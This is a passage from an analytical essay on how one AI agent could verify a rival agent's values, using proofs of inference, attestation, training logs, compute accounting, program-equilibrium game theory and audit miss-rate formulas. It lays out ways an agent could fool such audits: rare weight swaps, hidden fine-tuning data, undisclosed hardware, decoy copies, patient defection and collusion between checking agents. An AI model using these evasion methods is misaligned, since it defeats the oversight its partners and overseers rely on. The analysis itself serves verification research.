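A could accept weaker evidence that takes much less time to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which B commits to all the activations from one run of the network, and A asks to see a few of them along a path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a model on which a full proof took 388 seconds. However, the method replaces cryptographic assumptions with an assumption of separability, roughly that a different computation leaves recognisably different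 activations. B could try to build a network that violates this assumption.

Even a perfect proof covers only the answer it comes with. If B uses other weights for one decision in 1,000, and A demands proofs for 100 decisions chosen at random, A has about a 10 per cent chance of catching B. The prompt also affects how a model behaves, as it did for the student model that loved wolves. A therefore needs B to commit to its standing instructions and stored memory as well, or B could pass every check on W and still act as a different character.

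### Trusting the chip

Some processors can provide evidence of what software they are running, through a process called remote attestation. When such a machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. The chip then signs the hashes with a secret key that its maker put there and its owner cannot read. This works only if B can't get the key, because otherwise B could sign anything.

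Attestation requires far less computation than a cryptographic proof and works with ordinary floating-point arithmetic. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes the limits of attestation. A has to trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it, and whoever manages the keys. Current chips offer limited protection against someone who can physically open them, and B may own the building they are in. Present systems are also unsuitable for running the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. According to the summary, such evidence is probably insufficient by itself against an opponent with a state's resources. It suggests adding outside measurements, such as a data centre's power consumption.

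Neither attestation nor a proof stops B from replacing its weights later. But if A keeps asking for new evidence tied to the same hash, it will notice a replacement the next time B has to prove an answer. If B learns from experience, its weights will also change for legitimate reasons, and each change produces weights that A has not audited.

### Checking where the weights came from

A might check that each new version came from the previous one by the training B declared, instead of auditing every version from scratch. If the evidence went back to the random starting weights, it would also show whether the training data B disclosed are the data it used.

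Jia and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2021, called proof of learning. The trainer keeps a log of intermediate weights, θᵢ, and the data used at each step, xᵢ. As *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines it, a valid log satisfies

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

at every step, where g is the update rule and d measures the distance between two sets of weights. The tolerance ε allows for small differences between one computer and another, but it also leaves room for forgery. A trainer may be able to find other data that would have produced almost the same updates, and put those in the log instead.

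Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, make forgery harder:

1. B computes its random seed from a hash of all the training data. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data, so if B changes even one example, both change unpredictably.
2. B saves its weights at regular intervals and gives them to A, along with the data and the training code.
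3. A tests whether each saved version has memorised the data that B claims to have just used. Language models predict text they have just trained on slightly better than similar text they have not seen, and the difference is largest right after training on it.
4. A repeats the training between two saved versions if anything looks suspicious, such as an unusually large jump in the weights.

In experiments with GPT-2, these tests exposed a log that joined two separate training runs and another that contained invented intermediate weights. Excluding any repeated training, the tests used about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original run.

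The tests don't detect a modest amount of extra data in a few segments or small edits made directly to the weights, which are the attacks B would be likely to use. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, 6,000 examples were enough to change GPT-4o's character. If B hid such examples in one segment out of 1,000 and A repeated 10 segments at random, A would have a 1 per cent chance of including the altered segment. The method of fixing the seed also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the network generates its own data during training.

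In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record every update instead of occasional versions. For each update, the trainer stores short fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after. It signs the records in a chain, so changing an old record invalidates all the later ones. The trainer makes each weight fingerprint by projecting the weights onto a fixed set of directions and hashing the result. An undeclared change that doesn't show up in this fingerprint has to alter many weights at once, which makes A more likely to notice it when repeating a random sample of updates. For a model with 2 billion weights, recording slowed training by at most 19 per cent.

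The practical version of this system relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour or extract its code. That may be reasonable for their purpose of making published research more trustworthy, but it is a lot to assume about B, which could gain half of A's resources by breaking the program.

Cryptographic proofs of training avoid such assumptions but remain very slow. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), proving one fine-tuning step took about 17 seconds with a small adapter and 31 seconds with a larger one. If each step covers 2,048 tokens, a single prover working at the faster rate would need more than 8,000 years for the 32 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V4-Pro. This method also proves changes only to the adapter, not to all the weights. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the proving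 time for a 512-token challenge rose only from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds as the number of weights increased 104-fold, but a training run would contain an enormous number of such challenges.

### Accounting for everything else a rival runs

A proof that the audited weights produced an answer covers only that computation. B could still run a second agent on another machine, or a short program that overrides the network's decisions after a certain date. To rule these out, A has to know what all of B's hardware is doing, and therefore how much hardware B has.

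Researchers have studied this problem mainly for agreements between states. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips log occasional snapshots of the weights they hold. The owner would have to produce a training record that explains every snapshot. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes registers of everything a data centre's chips have done. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the recorded work in another data centre that both sides trust, and that centre would report only whether the results matched. B might still hide one workload inside another that it declares, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests restricting the form of declared programs. For example, code that B declares as training code should have the structure of gradient descent.

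Another proposal is to leave B no spare computing power. If B has computing power C and the audited program uses U, A gives B puzzles that use up the remaining C − U. A suitable puzzle is to find an input whose hash begins with 40 zeros in binary. B would need about a trillion attempts on average, but A can check the answer by computing one hash.

B could defeat this if it had a faster way to solve the puzzles, or if it could run the audited program more efficiently than A believes and use the time it saved. An honest B would also have no capacity left to defend itself. The proposal may therefore suit a brief negotiation, or a strong party supervising a weak one, better than a lasting peace between equals. At the AViD workshop, Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND outlined a related idea that uses memory. In one version, A fills B's unused memory with random data and keeps asking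 for pieces of it at short notice. Random data can't be compressed, so B can't make room for another program without losing some of what A might ask for.

All these methods fail if B has a data centre that A doesn't know about. They also have to account for almost all of B's chips. Suppose B has 10,000 chips and A can account for 99 per cent of them. The model in the FlashProve tests usually runs on eight chips, so the missing 100 could run 12 copies of it.

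Compute accounting also matters for B's successors, because B's present weights don't prevent it from training a new agent with different ones. Training a large model from scratch takes far more computing than running it, so A would be more likely to notice that than to find a small hidden program. But B could also copy its audited weights and fine-tune them on a few thousand examples, which takes very little computing. A would have to require an audit of every new agent before B gives it any power, and could enforce this only if it knew about every new agent.

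### When silence counts as bad news

All this evidence requires B's help, so A needs to know what to conclude if B refuses. Economists have argued that only the worst partners would refuse. Suppose A rates possible partners from 0 to 100 by how much A would gain from settling with them, with every rating equally likely. B knows its own rating and can prove it. If nobody disclosed anything, A would treat every partner as a 50, so any B above 50 would gain by disclosing its rating. A would then assume that a silent B was below 50 and treat it as a 25, so any B above 25 would gain by disclosing too. This repeats until only a B at 0 has nothing to gain by disclosing. DiGiovanni and Clifton trace this result, called unravelling, to work that Grossman and Milgrom published separately in 1981.

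The argument holds only if B can't prove anything false, disclosure does not burden B, and A knows that B is able to disclose. Suppose half of all partners can't prove their rating, perhaps because no proof system handles their kind of network. Unravelling then stops at a rating of about 41. Any B rated below that stays silent, and A treats every silent partner as a 41, even though some are excellent partners who can't prove it. Today's proofs take a lot of computation and cover only some networks, so A can't infer much from a refusal.

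Even if proofs were free and perfect, B may have good reason to keep its weights secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two countries on the verge of war over a territory. Country 1 offers a split, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. Country 2 may be weak or strong, but either way it has a vulnerable site in one of two places. Country 1 would gain from a surprise attack on the right place but lose more from an attack on the wrong one, so it doesn't attack while both places seem equally likely. Inspectors could confirm that country 2 is strong, but they would also discover where it is vulnerable.

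A strong country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out. If country 1 thinks country 2 is unlikely to be strong, it offers only what a weak opponent would accept. The strong country rejects the offer and goes to war, although both sides would have preferred a settlement based on its true strength.

A neural network's weights are a severe case of this. They contain B's skills and plans as well as its values. Someone who has the weights can copy them and search for prompts that manipulate B, trying millions without B knowing. B can't send only the part that concerns its values, since nobody knows how to separate it from the rest.

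B's weights would also reveal the worst deal it would accept. In the example from section 1, a fight was worth 50 to each side on average and a settlement 60. If A learns that B would accept anything above 50, A can offer 51 and keep the difference. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses situations like this, in which the informed party does not want to reveal everything about itself because the other side would then offer only the minimum it would accept. In some equilibria, being able to disclose evidence leaves the informed party worse off than having none to disclose.

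### Copies that inspect each other

DiGiovanni and Clifton address this by having B reveal its private information only to a partner whose program will reveal its own and keep to an agreed plan. They prove that agents able to disclose conditionally in this way can reach, in equilibrium, any achievable outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure if the others punished it. These outcomes include ones where no agent could do better without another doing worse. In the war example, country 2 would let the inspectors in only if country 1 had bound itself not to attack the weak point.

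Such agents can loop forever. A's program runs B's to see whether B will cooperate, B's program runs A's for the same reason, and neither finishes. DiGiovanni and Clifton break the loop by having each program, with a small probability ε, cooperate without checking. A shared random signal makes the programs do this together. A cheat can exploit this unconditional cooperation, but if ε is 1 per cent, it can expect to gain at most about 2 per cent of the highest payoff in the game.

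As soon as A can read B's program, however, it may learn B's secrets whether or not B agreed to reveal them. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest using copies:

1. A and B each place a copy of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can read each other completely but can't act on the outside world.
2. The copies work out what the two programs would do and what each would agree to disclose.
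3. They report only this to the originals.
4. If a copy tries to send out anything that the other agent's program refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

For A and B, the report might contain only the terms of a settlement or the news that none is possible. That news would still reveal a little, because A would know that B had turned down the terms or failed the inspection.

The box solves the problem of secrecy only if both agents trust it and the originals cannot back out of what their copies agreed. The copies must also understand each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that commitments may be implicit in a neural network's weights, so agents from different developers may not be able to read each other's commitments unless the developers planned for it. They regard the scheme as an ideal that no present institution or AI system can meet.

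The copies also have to be genuine, since B could put a milder agent in the box. To help show this, the box could report a hash of the weights it examined, and B could attach proofs of inference to its later decisions, showing that weights with that hash produced them. A would never see the weights, but it would know that the decisions with proofs came from the weights that passed inspection. Each part of this arrangement exists at least as a prototype or a proposal, but the arrangement wouldn't cover decisions B makes without proofs or anything else B runs.

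### Becoming easier to inspect

B could reduce these difficulties by changing itself. If it wants the settlement, it could move to hardware that A can examine, run on fewer machines, or rebuild itself in a form whose goals are easy to read. Airport security works partly in this way. Most travellers leave contraband at home, and the people who design the checkpoint need not be cleverer than every smuggler, as long as smuggling is more trouble than it is worth.

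The comparison is weaker where the stakes are higher. Airport screeners know roughly what people might carry, and an airport can survive an occasional mistake, but A doesn't know what B might try and could lose everything through a single mistake. If B has compressed itself to fit on one transparent machine, it may also have left a larger version running elsewhere, and what A learns about the small version may not apply to the large one.

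An honest B would also take risks by rebuilding itself to be transparent. It would probably lose some ability, and being smaller and simpler would make it easier to attack. It would also have to make sure that the rebuilt agent kept its values. If B is a neural network, it may be no better than A at reading those values from its own weights, so it could end up with a transparent successor that has different values.

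### Building a successor together

Dai proposes that A and B merge by handing everything to a new agent, which avoids inspecting B. Critics object that this only restates the original problem, because A must now trust an agent that B helped to make. The two sides must first agree on a design, although each will suspect the other's suggestions. B could secretly build a second agent that serves B alone, or hold back some of its resources and attack once A has handed over its own. The critics also ask why, if a trustworthy successor is possible, A and B couldn't simply make themselves trustworthy.

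Defenders reply that who controls the system being inspected matters a great deal. When A inspects B, B chose the hardware, kept the records and has a reason to deceive. If A and B build a new agent together on neutral ground, both control the site equally and watch every step, and neither has to expose its own weights. People do something similar when they found a company or an international organisation with its own rules and budget instead of relying on one another's promises.

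The reply is convincing about the origin of the weights. A and B would both know the training code and data, and they could choose the random seed together. Each would pick a number and send the other a hash of it. Once both had the hashes, they would reveal their numbers and use the sum as the seed, so neither could pick a convenient one. Each could keep a full copy of the trained weights and later ask for proofs that the successor was still running them.

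A and B could control the training jointly and still not know what it will produce. The experiments with number lists suggest that B could contribute data that look harmless and still shift the successor's preferences. A could insist on data from a source that neither side controls, but both would still have to audit the trained network. They would have its full training history and could both test it freely, but they would be using the same incomplete methods that A would have used on B. A would also still have to establish that B had handed over everything, which again requires accounting for all of B's hardware.

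## How complete an audit must be before a rival can rely on it

A's methods will leave part of the network unexplained, whether A audits B or a successor the two build together. A therefore has to decide how much it must know before it acts. The easiest case to analyse is one where both sides see everything.

### Cooperation under full transparency

The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium in 2004. He proved that programs that read each other in full can support, in equilibrium, any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure if the other tried to minimise its payoff. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates the result.

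Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma a lone defector gets 3, a lone cooperator gets −1, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and mutual defection gives each 0. Each player can secure 0 by defecting, so mutual cooperation qualifies as an equilibrium. So does a lopsided arrangement in which A always cooperates and B defects half the time, which gives A 0.5 and B 2.5 on average. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium too. Even complete knowledge of B would therefore not guarantee A a fair settlement.

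Tennenholtz's proof uses exact-match programs like CliqueBot, which need every character of the other program's text but don't need to interpret it. An exact-match test is no use to A, because B has different values and so can't be an exact copy of A.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study programs that check one property instead. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. It is essentially DupocBot from section 1 without the limit on proof length. Two FairBots might seem to be stuck, since each is waiting for a proof about the other. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that they aren't. It says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate":

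1. If P has a proof, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates. Both then cooperate, so P is true.
2. The formal system can prove step 1 from the definition of FairBot.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
4. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

This works even if two programmers wrote their FairBots in different languages.

A real search for a proof has to stop somewhere, so it matters what the agent does by default when it hasn't found one. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares DupocBot with its mirror image, CupodBot ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"), and proves that CupodBot never exploits an opponent. If CupodBot may only search proofs of up to ten characters, it cooperates with a program that always defects, because even a proof that the program defects is longer than that. With a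 limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

CupodBot tends to err by trusting a bad partner, and DupocBot by rejecting a good one. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when the two meet, CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot wrongly defects at every search limit, because DupocBot can't find a short enough proof that CupodBot will cooperate.

Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. If so, and if A behaved like DupocBot, A would reject every partner that runs on such a network, including those with acceptable values.

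### When each side sees only part of the other

Duclaux and colleagues model less complete inspections by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. A transparency map τ determines that belief. For each program π that B might submit, τ(π) lists the probabilities that A's program assigns to the programs it could be facing. Full transparency puts all the probability on π, while with no transparency the list is the same whatever B submits. Questioning a model without seeing its weights falls between these two cases.

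A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it submits and any belief that program receives, it could switch to another program that takes any action it likes and looks the same to the other player. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, reading each other's programs adds no new outcomes in pure equilibria, where neither player chooses its program at random. The outcomes are exactly the pure equilibria of the original game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma the only one is mutual defection.

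The proof is short:

1. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, and that A's program takes action a while B's takes action b.
2. Let x be B's best action against a in the original game.
3. B has another program that takes action x and looks the same to A.
4. If B switches to it, A's program receives the same belief as before and still takes action a. B now gets what x earns against a.
5. B can't gain by switching, because the programs were in equilibrium. So b was already as good against a as x.
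6. The same argument applies to A, so a and b form an equilibrium of the original game.

Conversely, if actions a and b form an equilibrium of the original game, two programs that always take those actions are also in equilibrium, because neither reacts to the other.

The first five steps use only B's undetectable deviations, which alone are enough to prevent cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. B defects in every pure equilibrium, and A then also defects, because it would get −1 by cooperating and can always secure 0. Letting B see all of A therefore does not help if A can't see the part of B that matters.

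Partial transparency can still be useful. Critch and colleagues cite work by Halpern, Pass and Capraro in which "translucent" players, who can partly see through one another, have more opportunities to cooperate. Under the theorem, A needs evidence that would necessarily change if B changed its conduct. If A knew 99 per cent of B's weights, but B could control its treatment of A through the rest, the 99 per cent would not help.

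Duclaux and colleagues give black-box testing as an example. If A sees only B's answers to a set of tests, B can behave as it likes on every other input. Testing restrains B only if B can't tell the real situation from a test. White-box access leaves B less freedom, though the undetectability proofs in section 6 show that it may keep some. But the theorem assumes complete freedom, so it doesn't cover a B that can hide some changes but not others.

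### How much transparency cooperation required in a small game

Duclaux and colleagues measured the effect of partial transparency with eight simple programs and the payoffs above. The programs included DupocBot, CupodBot, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. Each received a probability distribution over possible opponents, with most of the probability on programs that resembled the real one. It cooperated if the opponents it would cooperate with had a combined probability that reached a set threshold, which the researchers call caution.

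They built the blurred pictures in two ways, one based on how similarly programs behave and one on how similar their code is. For each level of caution, they looked for the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

| Caution | Transparency needed, similarity of behaviour | Transparency needed, similarity of code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
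| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

They also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation when transparency was at or above the level in the table, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. No population ended in full cooperation when transparency was lower.

Transparency here is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average:

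t = 1 − H(B | S) / log₂ N

N is the number of programs, and H(B | S) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the opponent B after the signal S. Eight equally likely programs give 3 bits of uncertainty. At t = 0.48, about 1.56 bits remain, roughly the same uncertainty as with three equally likely opponents.

At caution 1, cooperation required full transparency partly because of how the researchers built the signals. Any less transparent signal leaves some probability that the other program always defects, so a program that requires certainty can't rule that out. A would have the same problem if it required certainty about B.

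The other thresholds can't be applied directly to neural networks, because transparency measures how well A can identify B, and only some of the information that identifies B concerns its values. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights. Even if each held only one bit of information, a perfectly reliable answer to "are this network's values acceptable?" would supply at most one bit out of 1.6 trillion. A would then know what it needed to know with a transparency of less than one in a trillion. A could also know almost every weight, with a transparency close to 1, and still miss the few that make B hostile.

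The results also depend on an open question about the length of certain proofs. Duclaux and colleagues assume one answer in the table. Under the other answer, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. They also acknowledge a wide gap between their toy programs and large networks.

They also regard cooperation as a danger when developers use AI agents to check one another. If the agents can read each other well enough to reach a settlement, they may agree not to report each other.

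### Cooperation based on one number

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show that agents may be able to cooperate with very little information. Each program receives one number that measures how differently the two programs make the decision at hand. It cooperates if the number is no higher than a threshold chosen in advance.

In the example, each program gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each program receives a number equal to the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, this number never exceeds 1, so both programs always cooperate.

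If B lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect occasionally, the gap becomes 0.1, so B cooperates 80 per cent of the time and A 90 per cent. In this game, A's cooperation is worth 3 to B and B's own defection is worth 1, so B gets 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.9 on average, less than the 3 it had before. B can't defect more often without becoming more different from A, and A responds to the difference.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that a single number can support every outcome that full transparency can, if the measure is chosen to suit each outcome. In the proof, the measure is 0 if both players submitted exactly the planned programs and 1 otherwise. A would see only that digit, but whoever computed it would still have to know both programs exactly. A trusted mediator could do this without showing A the weights, much like the secure box in section 7.

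They then trained neural networks in a more complex version of the dilemma, in which full cooperation pays −1 and full defection −5. In a preliminary stage, the networks learned to do well against copies of themselves and against randomly generated opponents. When pairs of these networks trained against each other, 26 of 28 pairs settled into partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all the runs was −2.77. The researchers also trained 26 pairs without the preliminary stage, and these generally ended in mutual defection.

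Similarity in one decision is a poor substitute for knowing what B values. A and B could divide resources by the same method and then each use their share in ways the other finds abhorrent. A would need a measure of similarity that also covered what B does after the settlement, and getting one requires an audit.

### An illustrative rule for sharing

In these games, the worst a partner can do is defect once. A simple rule can include a B whose values would make sharing a disaster. The rule here is an illustration with invented numbers, and it needs five quantities:

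- q, the probability before the audit that B's values are acceptable
- G, how much A gains by sharing with an acceptable B instead of refusing
- L, how much A loses by sharing with an unacceptable B instead of refusing
- m, the miss rate, or the share of unacceptable agents that pass the audit
- f, the false alarm rate, or the share of acceptable agents that fail it.

An acceptable agent that passes comes along with probability q(1 − f), and an unacceptable one that passes with probability (1 − q)m. Sharing with agents that pass is worthwhile if

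q(1 − f)G ≥ (1 − q)mL

which is the same as

m ≤ [q / (1 − q)] · (G / L) · (1 − f)

If q = 0.5, G = 2, L = 100 and f = 0.1, then m can be at most 1.8 per cent. At that rate, 450 acceptable agents and 9 unacceptable ones would pass out of 1,000. A would gain 450 × 2 = 900 from the acceptable agents and lose 9 × 100 = 900 from the unacceptable ones, and so break even. A therefore needs a probability of about 98 per cent that an agent that has passed is acceptable. This required probability is A's caution, as Duclaux and colleagues use the word.

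The permitted miss rate depends heavily on the stakes and on what A believed beforehand. With G = 2 and f = 0.1 as before, it is:

| Probability that B is acceptable, before the audit | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 50% | 18% | 1.8% | 0.018% |
| 90% | any | 16% | 0.16% |

"Any" means that A could share without an audit. For the values in the right-hand column, A could hardly find out whether its audit was good enough. To be 95 per cent confident that the audit's miss rate is below 1.8 per cent, A would have to test it on about 165 unacceptable agents and catch them all. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.018 per cent, A would need more than 16,000 such agents. The test agents would also have to resemble B.

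Today's audits fall far short of this standard. The AuditBench agent failed in about 78 per cent of runs on the hardest models. If A's audit missed unacceptable agents that often, with q and f as in the example, A could share only if L were no more than about 1.2 times G.

A could combine several audits. If two audits each miss 10 per cent of unacceptable agents and their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent of those agents will pass both. But the mistakes may not be independent. Two probes trained on similar examples are likely to miss the same agents, and a rival that has learned to defeat one may be able to defeat both. Combining audits also increases false alarms. If each audit independently rejects 10 per cent of acceptable agents and A requires B to pass both, A will reject 19 per cent of acceptable agents.

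### The cost of rejecting an acceptable partner

An auditor can usually reduce the miss rate by rejecting anything that looks slightly suspicious, but this raises the false alarm rate. A's average gain from auditing B and sharing if it passes is

q(1 − f)G − (1 − q)mL − qfX

where X is any extra harm from rejecting an acceptable agent, beyond the lost gain G. B might take the rejection as a sign of hostility, for instance, and begin to arm. For q = 0.5, G = 2 and L = 100, three possible audits compare as follows:

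| Audit | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Average gain if X = 0 | Average gain if X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Strict | 0.2% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Very strict | 0.1% | 70% | 0.25 | −0.10 |

If rejection means only that A loses the settlement, the strict audit is best. If rejection also does a little harm, the lenient audit is better, and the very strict one is worse than refusing everybody without an audit. So the audit that looks safest can be a bad choice even if A cares only about its own interests.

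The extra harm also lowers the miss rate at which an audit is worth holding:

m ≤ [q / (1 − q)] · [(1 − f)G − fX] / L

With X = 10 and f = 0.1, the limit falls from 1.8 to 0.8 per cent. The limit reaches zero at a false alarm rate of about 17 per cent, so even an audit that never passed an unacceptable agent would not be worth holding at that rate.

The formula counts only what A loses. An acceptable B that fails the audit also loses its share of the settlement, and may have to fight a war that neither side wanted. If A cares about this, it should add B's loss to X. Otherwise, it will choose a stricter audit than someone who weighed both agents' interests equally.

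### Deterring disguise

So far, the rule has treated unacceptable agents as if they would apply for a settlement whatever the audit was like. Some might stay away if they expected to fail. Suppose an unacceptable B would gain b by passing, lose c by being caught, and have to spend k on disguising its values. If it doesn't apply, it gets 0. Its average gain from disguise is

mb − (1 − m)c − k

so disguise doesn't pay if

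m < (c + k) / (b + c)

With b = 100, c = 20 and k = 5, the miss rate only has to be below about 21 per cent, which is much easier to achieve than 1.8 per cent. An imperfect audit that deters unacceptable agents also raises the share of acceptable agents among those that still apply. If half of all agents are unacceptable and 90 per cent of these stay away, the ratio q / (1 − q) among applicants rises from 1 to 10. In the earlier example, A could then accept a miss rate of 18 per cent instead of 1.8 per cent.

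Deterrence may fail when A needs it most. If A would fight an unacceptable B anyway, B has little to lose by being caught, so c may be close to zero. With c = 0, the miss rate must be below k/b to deter B, or 5 per cent in this example. If B can also copy a disguise that someone else has developed, k is close to zero as well, and almost any chance of passing makes the attempt worthwhile.

A could raise c by threatening a harsher penalty, but honest agents would sometimes suffer it too. With a penalty of 20, an honest agent that gains 10 by passing and fails 10 per cent of the time expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. With a penalty of 100, it expects to lose 1, so it won't apply.

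Deterrence also has no effect on a B that doesn't know it has an unacceptable value. Ordinary training could produce such a value without anyone intending it, and B could take the audit in good faith. And if deterrence works so well that nearly every applicant is acceptable, A will be tempted to save money by auditing less carefully. Once B expects this, it again has an incentive to disguise an unacceptable value. A therefore has to commit to careful audits, even though they will usually seem unnecessary.

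### Four kinds of completeness

A miss rate compresses several different gaps into one number. An audit can be complete or incomplete over mechanisms, situations, time and adversaries:

| Completeness over | What the audit has to cover | An audit that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms | Every part of the network that could affect how B treats A | It explains 95% of the neurons, and the plan against A lies in the rest |
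| Situations | Every context B could encounter after the audit | Its tests never include a division of resources |
| Time | B after further learning, and any successors it builds | It reads only today's weights |
| Adversaries | Every disguise that B could afford | Its miss rate comes from models that nobody designed to defeat it |

Testing a system in every possible situation can sometimes replace explaining all of its mechanisms. The small transformer in section 6 has only 16.8 million possible sequences, so researchers could run it on all of them and learn exactly how it behaves without explaining any of its parts. B has far too many possible inputs for this, so A would have to use an explanation of B's mechanisms to cover the situations it can't test. That explanation has to include everything that could matter in those situations.

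Neither substitute accounts for later changes in B's values if B goes on learning. Suppose B has a 1 per cent chance each year of drifting from acceptable to unacceptable values. Over 50 years the chance is about 39 per cent, so even a perfect initial audit would become less reliable over time. A could repeat the audit if B still consented once it was stronger, and if proofs of the kind described in section 7 confirmed that A was inspecting the right weights.

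The average miss rate understates the risk from a rival that knows which disguise works best. If B could use one of three disguises, which get past the audit 1, 2 and 60 per cent of the time, a test that tried all three equally often would show a miss rate of 21 per cent. If B knew which disguise worked best, it would pass 60 per cent of the time, and A should use that figure in its rule. If B had to guess, its chance of passing would be closer to 21 per cent. A therefore benefits from keeping some of its methods secret, though secrecy also makes it harder for an honest B to see that the audit is fair.

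Small gaps can add up. If a hidden value could get through in any of the four ways, each with a probability of 0.5 per cent, the total miss rate could be nearly 2 per cent, which is above the limit in the main example.

A could also reduce the stakes until an incomplete audit was good enough. If it transferred resources in ten stages and could stop after the first betrayal, it might lose 10 instead of 100, which would raise the permitted miss rate from 1.8 to 18 per cent. But a patient B would behave well until the last stage, or until A could no longer stop it. Stages help if B can't wait or if its hidden value affects its behaviour early.

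### Whether A would have to simulate B completely

Some people argue that no checklist can find an unknown danger in a mind as complex as B's, so A could be sure of B's motives only by simulating B completely. That would take much more computing power than B has, so two agents of similar strength could never verify each other. The reply, from the airport checkpoint argument in section 7, is that an inspection only has to make cheating more trouble than honesty.

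The claim about simulation is too strong. A reader can tell what the delivery agent in section 1 wants without running it, and FairBot can prove what its opponent will do without simulating it. Simulation also isn't always sufficient. Running B's weights shows only how B responds to the inputs A supplies. To learn how B would behave after a settlement, A would have to simulate the world around B too, including A's own future decisions.

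Even a simulation of one decision can go on forever if B is simulating A at the same time. Cooper and colleagues describe a program that avoids this in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With a small probability ε it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's simulated move. If two such programs meet and ε is 1 per cent, the chain of simulations ends after 99 steps on average. With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, so the simulations would multiply faster than the random stops could end them. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared source of random numbers, which makes the simulated programs stop together.

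This approach works on programs that nobody can interpret, including neural networks. A simulated program also can't tell that it is in a simulation, because it receives the same kind of input as the real one. That is easy to arrange when the input is only the other player's program and some random numbers, but much harder when B expects to see a whole world. Language models already report suspicions that they are being tested.

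The objection about computing power is partly right. If A and B have equally fast hardware, A can repeat any decision of B's in about the time B took to make it. But to see the next ten years of B's decisions in one year, A would need about ten times B's computing power. Without that, A could check B's past conduct or a sample of possible futures, but not B's whole future.

The deterrence formula shows when the checkpoint argument works. An airport can tolerate a high miss rate because smugglers have a lot to lose and usually gain little. B may gain half of A's resources and have nothing to lose, so the permitted miss rate is much lower. An airport has also dealt with many smugglers, so it can estimate how often it catches them, whereas A may get only one chance to deal with B. The checkpoint argument refutes the claim that only a full simulation could be enough, but it doesn't show that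 any checkpoint A could build now would deter B.

### Auditing one property instead of all values

FairBot checks only whether its opponent will cooperate with it, not what the opponent's goals are. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, this is enough to protect it. Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which also checks that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. The second check lets it take advantage of a program that cooperates with everyone, by defecting against it, but makes it no safer than FairBot.

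A could likewise ask whether B has one property that would make it an acceptable partner, whatever its other values are. The auditors would then have a specific suspicion to test, which the experiments in section 5 suggest is easier than searching for anything that might be wrong. They wouldn't have to reject B for odd preferences that would never affect A. B would also reveal less about its plans and the worst deal it would accept, so it would have less reason to refuse the audit.

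A might need to audit only whether B keeps its bargains. If B would reliably keep any agreement it made, A could write everything it cared about into the agreement and ignore the rest of B's values. The agreement might say that B will not build on A's share or create animals that suffer. Instead of auditing B's values, A would have to write a complete agreement and find out whether B would keep it when A could no longer punish a breach.

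Both tasks may be hard. If B follows the letter of the agreement but doesn't respect what A meant, it will look for abhorrent things that A forgot to forbid. B may also have kept every bargain so far only because it expected to need partners again, a reason that disappears once B is strong enough to do without them. A therefore has to learn why B keeps bargains and whether B's other values could outweigh that reason. In a neural network, where one value may interact with many others, this could require almost as much inspection as the full audit it was meant to replace.

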